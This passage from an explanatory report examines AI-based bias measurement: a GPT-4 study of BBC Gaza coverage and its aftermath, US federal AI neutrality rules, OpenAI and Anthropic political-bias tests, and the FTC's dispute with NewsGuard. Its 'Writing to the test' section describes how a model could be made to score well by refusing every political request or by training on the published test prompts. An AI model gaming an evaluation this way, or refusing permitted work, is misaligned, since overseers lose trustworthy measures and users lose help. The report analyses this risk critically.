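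AlShebli and colleagues call casualty figures a "crude baseline" because a sudden massacre attracts more attention than deaths spread over months. They also found that the BBC described individual Israeli civilians once for every five mentions of Israelis as a group, compared with about once for every eight such mentions for Palestinians. That comparison depends less on the number of casualties, though reporters' access to victims could affect it.

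The BBC's choice of interviewees raises a similar problem. According to PPC Land, the report found that 63% of Israeli interviewees were civilians and 33% were officials, compared with 92% and 4% for Palestinians. A grieving parent usually gets more sympathy than an army spokesman, so this choice would raise the Palestinian score. Asserson's team considers the difference in interviewees an imbalance. Freedman replies that officials carry more authority and that Israel has a much larger public relations operation. GPT-4 could not determine from an article who else had been available, or whether the BBC had interviewed the other side an hour earlier.

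Counts of terms have the same limitation. The report found that the BBC referred to Hamas as a health ministry more often than as a terrorist organization, 593 times compared with 409. A reporter who attributes each new casualty figure to the Gaza health ministry raises the first number without expressing any view of Hamas.

### The comparison with the BBC's own output

The data scientists tried to avoid choosing a baseline. They argued that the BBC's headlines should match its articles and that its Arabic service should match its English one, without saying what the right ratio was. This is the most promising part of the method, because an article and its headline concern the same event.

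However, the way the ratio is calculated may account for some of the gap. Items sympathetic to both sides count once for each, which pulls the ratio toward 1. GPT-4 rated 16% of articles as sympathetic to both sides, but fewer than 1% of headlines, which have little room for two points of view. The invented figures below match the reported ratios and the reported share of mixed articles.

| Out of 300 | Articles | Headlines |
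|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for both sides | 48 | 0 |
| For Palestinians only | 48 | 48 |
| For Israelis only | 16 | 16 |
| For neither | 188 | 236 |
| Sympathy ratio | 96 ÷ 64 = 1.5 | 48 ÷ 16 = 3 |

In this example, every one-sided article has a matching headline and every mixed article has a neutral one, yet the ratio doubles. If more of the real articles were one-sided, this effect would explain less of the gap. The full counts for all four answers would be enough to work out how much it explains.

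Shani-Narkiss's company, InnoHives, later ran a similar analysis of nearly 3,000 articles by CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. BriefGlance's *AI Report Accuses CBC of Systemic Bias in Israel-Hamas War Coverage* reports that CBC's headlines, like the BBC's, were more sympathetic to Palestinians than its articles. Either both broadcasters slant their headlines the same way, or the method tends to produce this result with short texts.

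The gap between Arabic and English articles is harder to attribute to length. But the two services choose different stories for different audiences, and translation can change the tone of a text.

### A stronger design

A better study would first list attacks on both sides from a source that neither side controls, then collect every report of each attack from the BBC and a range of other outlets. If the BBC's reports were consistently more sympathetic to one side than other outlets' reports of the same attacks, the attacks themselves could not explain the difference. The Asserson team's large collection of headlines would be a good starting point. To study selection bias, researchers could also record which attacks the BBC did not report.

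They would need people to rate several hundred of these items without seeing the model's answers. The raters should include supporters of each side and people with no strong view. Shani-Narkiss says his team found that people's opinions do not affect whether they think a headline creates sympathy. That is surprising, because opposing partisans often see the same article as hostile to their own side. Separate results for each group would test the claim.

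The researchers should also choose the questions and models in advance and publish the rating for every item. Published ratings would help resolve disputes such as the one over *Newsnight*, a BBC current affairs program. The report claimed that the program had broadcast nothing positive to Israel in four months, but Freedman cites an episode on October 13, 2023, that featured Benjamin Netanyahu and several other pro-Israel voices. From the ratings, readers could see how the team had classified that episode and why.

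Even a well-measured difference would only show which coverage needs an explanation. Someone who knows the guidelines would still have to read the items and judge whether the BBC had a good editorial reason for them.

### What followed in complaints, regulation and Parliament

Asserson appealed the BBC's rejection and was still waiting for an answer in spring 2025. He had also raised the possibility of a judicial review, in which a court would decide whether the BBC had acted lawfully.

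Within days, the report was the subject of a written question in Parliament about its implications for government policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *BBC* (2024). The minister, Stephanie Peacock, answered in October 2024 that the government should not interfere in the BBC's editorial decisions and that Ofcom was responsible for holding the BBC to its duties. She did not comment on the findings or the use of AI. Parallel Parliament's *BBC* (2025) records the government giving much the same answer about Ofcom's role in December 2025.

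Ofcom's procedures give it little opportunity to consider aggregate scores. People normally have to complain to the BBC first, and Ofcom then assesses complaints about BBC online material one item at a time. The report's most striking AI result concerns BBC Arabic, which is part of the World Service and therefore outside Ofcom's remit over online material.

Ofcom found a serious breach in the BBC's coverage of Gaza because the BBC had not told viewers of one documentary that the narrator's father held a position in the Hamas-run administration. Ofcom judged this omission materially misleading. A sympathy score would not have revealed it, because the father's job was not in the program.

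In November 2025, the BBC's director general and head of news resigned after a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's standards committee, criticized the editing of a speech by Donald Trump and coverage of the war. Sigan, in *'Truth wins'*, an interview with Shani-Narkiss, credits the Asserson report with paving the way for this. The report may have added to the pressure, but the memo's evidence on BBC Arabic came from a review by the standards committee's own adviser, David Grossman. According to The Jerusalem Post, the committee ordered his review after an internal one in July 2024 had found no red flags. Grossman compared English and Arabic coverage from May to October 2024, a later period than Asserson's.

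The House of Commons media committee questioned Prescott and members of the BBC board that month. The Jewish Chronicle reports that much of the session concerned the leak and how the BBC is run. Prescott said he did not consider the BBC "institutionally biased" (Khaleej Times, *BBC is not 'institutionally biased', says author of critical memo*, 2025).

On December 2, 2026, the BBC board announced an independent review of its coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, led by the former senior civil servant Jonathan Stephens. The Asserson report had called for such a review, but critics on the other side had also pressed the BBC. Middle East Eye's *BBC coverage of Israel's war on Gaza 'systematically biased against Palestinians'* describes an analysis of more than 35,000 items by the Muslim Council of Britain's Centre for Media Monitoring. Semblen's *BBC orders independent review of its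 Israel-Palestine coverage* (2026) reports that the five-member panel will take about a year to review coverage from just before October 7, 2023 to October 2025, including BBC Arabic. The panel could rerun the Asserson team's questions on matched events, with its own human raters, before deciding whether to give the answers any weight.

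## US government neutrality rules and bias ratings

In 2025, the White House told federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, restricted how advertising companies can use ratings of news outlets. Both policies were in force in late 2026. The purchasing rules concern the answers AI models give, not news articles. The FTC's dispute is with NewsGuard, whose journalists rate outlets by hand, so it concerns the influence of ratings, not automation.

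### What AI suppliers must show

President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on July 23, 2025. The order sets two principles for the LLMs that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and indicate when those answers are uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" requires that developers not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to federal purchases. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

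The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) lists what agencies must request and what they may add.

| Information from the supplier | When the agency requests it |
|---|---|
| Policy on acceptable uses | Always |
| Summary of the model, system or training data | Always |
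| Guides for users | Always |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Always |
| Results and methods of the supplier's own bias tests | If the agency decides it needs them |
| Standing instructions that shape the model's answers | If the agency decides it needs them |
| Changes made to comply with foreign regulations | If the agency decides it needs them |

The guidance prescribes no test or pass mark, so a supplier could meet the minimum requirements without measuring political bias. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable, but must do so before extending them.

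Two reasons for keeping the neutrality rules light are that many agencies buy through resellers who know little about how a developer trained the model, and that one test would not suit every use. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which accuracy is likely to matter more than political neutrality.

The penalty is still serious, because an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. An official must decide whether an answer was biased, and the guidance provides no method for doing so. The neutrality principle also depends partly on intent. A model may lean left or right because of its training text, without anyone intending it. Testing its answers can reveal the lean but not the intent. A developer who then corrects the lean must decide where the center is, which is itself a political judgment.

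Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force since March 11, 2026, the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own models

Two of the largest AI developers have published automated tests of political bias in their models' answers. OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), and Anthropic described its own in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025).

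OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing a political question without good reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models such as GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Charged liberal prompts pulled answers away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of good responses scored above zero. Small scores are hard to interpret because part of each may come from the grader's strictness.

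OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers answers about recipes and computer code as well as politics. If 1% of answers were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of the political answers were biased.

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for an argument that the Democrats' healthcare policy is better, and the other for an argument that the Republicans' is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough.

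| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models repeat the grading. GPT-5 agreed with it in 92% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%, compared with 85% for human raters. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were more consistent than people. They may well be, but LLMs can also agree with one another more than with people, as they did in the definitions experiment by Wessel and colleagues.

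Claude's grades placed two competitors above both Claude models, so they show no obvious bias toward Claude. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test with a different grader.

OpenAI judged each answer alone, while Anthropic compared two answers with each other. A model that volunteered its own opinions could therefore do badly on OpenAI's test and still pass Anthropic's, provided it treated both sides the same way. GPT-5 was among OpenAI's least biased models and came fifth of six in Anthropic's ranking. These results do not conflict, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with earlier OpenAI models, but they show that a claim of "low bias" means little unless it names the test.

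In both cases the developer wrote the prompts, chose the grader and published the score, which is the kind of self-evaluation Hickok objects to. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date.

A good score on either test would not show that a model can detect media bias reliably. A chatbot can answer Democrats and Republicans equally well but still rate the Millbrook article differently when the party names change. Checking for this would require a separate test that swaps the party names in articles and compares the ratings.

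### The FTC's conditions on advertising companies

Advertisers use outlet ratings because software places most online ads. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than any advertiser could check. A low rating can therefore cost an outlet ad revenue from many companies that have never read its work.

The FTC addressed this when Omnicom, an advertising group, sought to buy its competitor Interpublic for $13.5 billion. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that without safeguards, combining the third- and fourth-largest buyers of advertising space would harm competition. The FTC was concerned that fewer, larger agencies would find it easier to agree on which publishers to boycott.

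The proposed order of June 2025 barred Omnicom from directing advertising based on a publisher's political viewpoint. NewsGuard says this wording would not have affected it, because it rates credibility, not politics. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, asked the FTC to broaden the wording, and the FTC did so that September.

FTC's *Decision and Order* covers three grounds for treating publishers differently:

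- political or ideological viewpoints, including views on whether news is true and labels such as "misinformation" or "bias"
- journalistic standards set by a third party
- commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI)

Omnicom's agencies may not use lists or ratings based on these grounds to place ads in the United States unless a client expressly directs them to. They also may not offer one client's list to another. The order lasts ten years, with a monitor for the first five. Omnicom must report how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested for political reasons.

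NewsGuard overstates the restriction when it calls this a government blacklist, because a client can still ask for its own list. But an agency can no longer offer NewsGuard's ratings as a standard safeguard, and ready-made ratings don't clearly qualify for an exception that covers lists developed at a particular client's direction. A cautious agency might avoid the ratings altogether. NewsGuard reports that one long-standing client decided not to renew its contract, citing "recent developments."

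The order also seems to cover automated detectors, since it does not distinguish between ratings by people and by software. An agency that moved ads away from outlets because a program scored the outlets as biased would be acting on a prohibited ground, unless its client had requested the move.

The FTC has since extended these conditions across the industry. It settled with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis in April 2026. The FTC and several states sued another agency, Havas, on June 30, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States in Promoting Competition* (2026). They alleged that the large agencies had worked through trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor." Havas settled, and the FTC reports that all of the "Big Six" agencies are now under similar orders.

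### The arguments on each side

The dispute also concerns the FTC's May 2025 demand for documents from NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that both the demand and the Omnicom order punished it for its journalism. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson gave the FTC's reply to many of the same arguments.

| Issue | NewsGuard | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The chairman dislikes its ratings | The FTC is investigating whether companies colluded to boycott publishers |
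| Singling out | The chairman had criticized NewsGuard by name before taking office | NewsGuard's was one of 17 outstanding demands, and the Omnicom order does not name it |
| Burden | The demand covered nearly every document since 2018, and legal costs approached 30% of revenue from its advertising service | The scope was normal, and staff narrowed it in January 2026 |
| Effect | It has lost business and expects to lose more | It has not changed what it publishes |

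The FTC's argument about competition could apply even if every rating were unbiased and accurate, because publishers may have nowhere else to sell advertising if competing advertising agencies agree to avoid them. NewsGuard replies that it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that protect advertisers' reputations. This is a weak defense against the FTC's argument, because a small company could still supply a list that large ones agree to use.

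However, the Omnicom order not only bans agreements between competitors but also prevents an agency from choosing on its own to rely on these ratings. The FTC could answer that agencies using the same ratings can coordinate without a formal agreement. But the order restricts ratings about truthfulness and journalistic standards while leaving an agency free to use a default list based on price or audience size. Much of the strength of NewsGuard's free-speech argument comes from this distinction by subject.

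The number of companies under investigation is only modest evidence that the FTC treated NewsGuard fairly, because the FTC could have targeted several critics for similar reasons. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, received a demand in the same investigation, and a judge found that the group was likely to prove a First Amendment violation. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that an appeals court voted two to one in October 2025 to leave the judge's order blocking the probe in place.

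NewsGuard defends its ratings as nonpartisan by pointing out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. A few chosen pairs are weak evidence of neutrality, but a lower average for conservative outlets would not prove bias either, because outlets may differ in how often they publish false claims or correct mistakes. A better test would be to have raters with a mix of political views apply NewsGuard's criteria to the same outlets without knowing its scores.

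NewsGuard argues that the First Amendment would protect its ratings from government retaliation even if they were biased. In 2025, a federal court dismissed a suit by *Consortium News*, a left-leaning site with a low score, and treated NewsGuard's ratings as protected opinion. The dismissal protects NewsGuard's right to publish a rating but does not establish that the rating is accurate.

### Where the case stands

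The FTC withdrew its demand for documents on April 16, 2026, telling the court that it no longer needed them because of the new settlements. NewsGuard responded that the settlements had made the harm worse by cutting it off from more of its customers.

Judge Dabney Friedrich then declined to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. A NewsGuard attorney said the judge found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling could not undo, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The ruling did not settle whether the FTC had violated NewsGuard's rights. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing on October 6, the appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears to be undecided.

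### Who defines neutrality

The FTC's order treats the judgment that a news report is biased as a viewpoint, and advertising agencies may not act on it unless a client tells them to. Under the purchasing rules, bias is a defect, and an official who finds it can end the contract. The difference has some legal basis, because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what private companies say. But both policies need somebody to decide what is neutral, and neither explains how.

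The same answer can be judged neutral or biased depending on the definition used. The White House names DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. Brookings contrasts this with President Biden's order, which warned that careless use of AI had deepened existing inequities. Suppose an agency's model summarizes hiring at the Millbrook transit agency and mentions, without being asked, that few of the managers are women. An official following Biden's order might welcome the detail, while one following Trump's might see an ideological agenda.

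The two purchasing principles can also conflict. If one party accepts the audited figures on Millbrook's budget gap and the other denies that the gap exists, a truthful answer will favor the first party. A test that rewards equal treatment could give that answer a lower score.

### Writing to the test

When money depends on a score, people work to raise the score, which may or may not improve what it measures. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after discussing their ratings with it. Some of those changes, such as naming a site's owners, are useful to readers even if the site made them only to gain points.

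Slant is easier to disguise. A publisher that loses advertising over a bias score could replace "punishing fare hike" with "fare increase" and still leave out the budget gap. Wikipedia's volunteers had a similar worry about promoters using Tone Check.

AI developers have similar options. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides equally, which is why Anthropic counts refusals separately. A developer could also train a model on the published prompts, or teach it to add a sentence about opposing views to every answer. Either would raise the model's score without necessarily making it fairer on questions outside the test.

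An agency could make this harder by publishing the scoring rules and old prompts but keeping the next set secret until the test is over. It could also have someone other than the supplier run the test, and have several models and a politically mixed group of people grade the answers. If the graders disagreed about which of the tested models was more neutral, the agency would know not to base a contract on the difference.

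### The case for a published measure

These problems are not a reason to go without a measure. Without one, an official still has to judge whether an answer is biased, and the supplier may never learn what standard the official applied. With a published test, the supplier can see which answers failed, argue that the grader misread them and propose a better rule. Outsiders can also check whether the test treats both parties alike.

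NewsGuard publishes its criteria and gives reasons for each score, so a publisher can dispute a specific finding and an advertiser can decide that the criteria are wrong for its brand. The FTC's order is harder to contest in this way because it covers judgments about "politically or ideologically contested facts" but includes no test for deciding which facts are contested. Few advertising agencies would want to risk a violation to find out which facts the order covers.

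A precise published score can look more authoritative than it is. A purchasing officer may choose a model that scored 95% over one that scored 94%, although the gap could easily come from the choice of grader. It is safer to treat a low score as a reason to read the answers behind it. If the officer then rejects the model, the decision should cite those answers so that the supplier has something specific to dispute.
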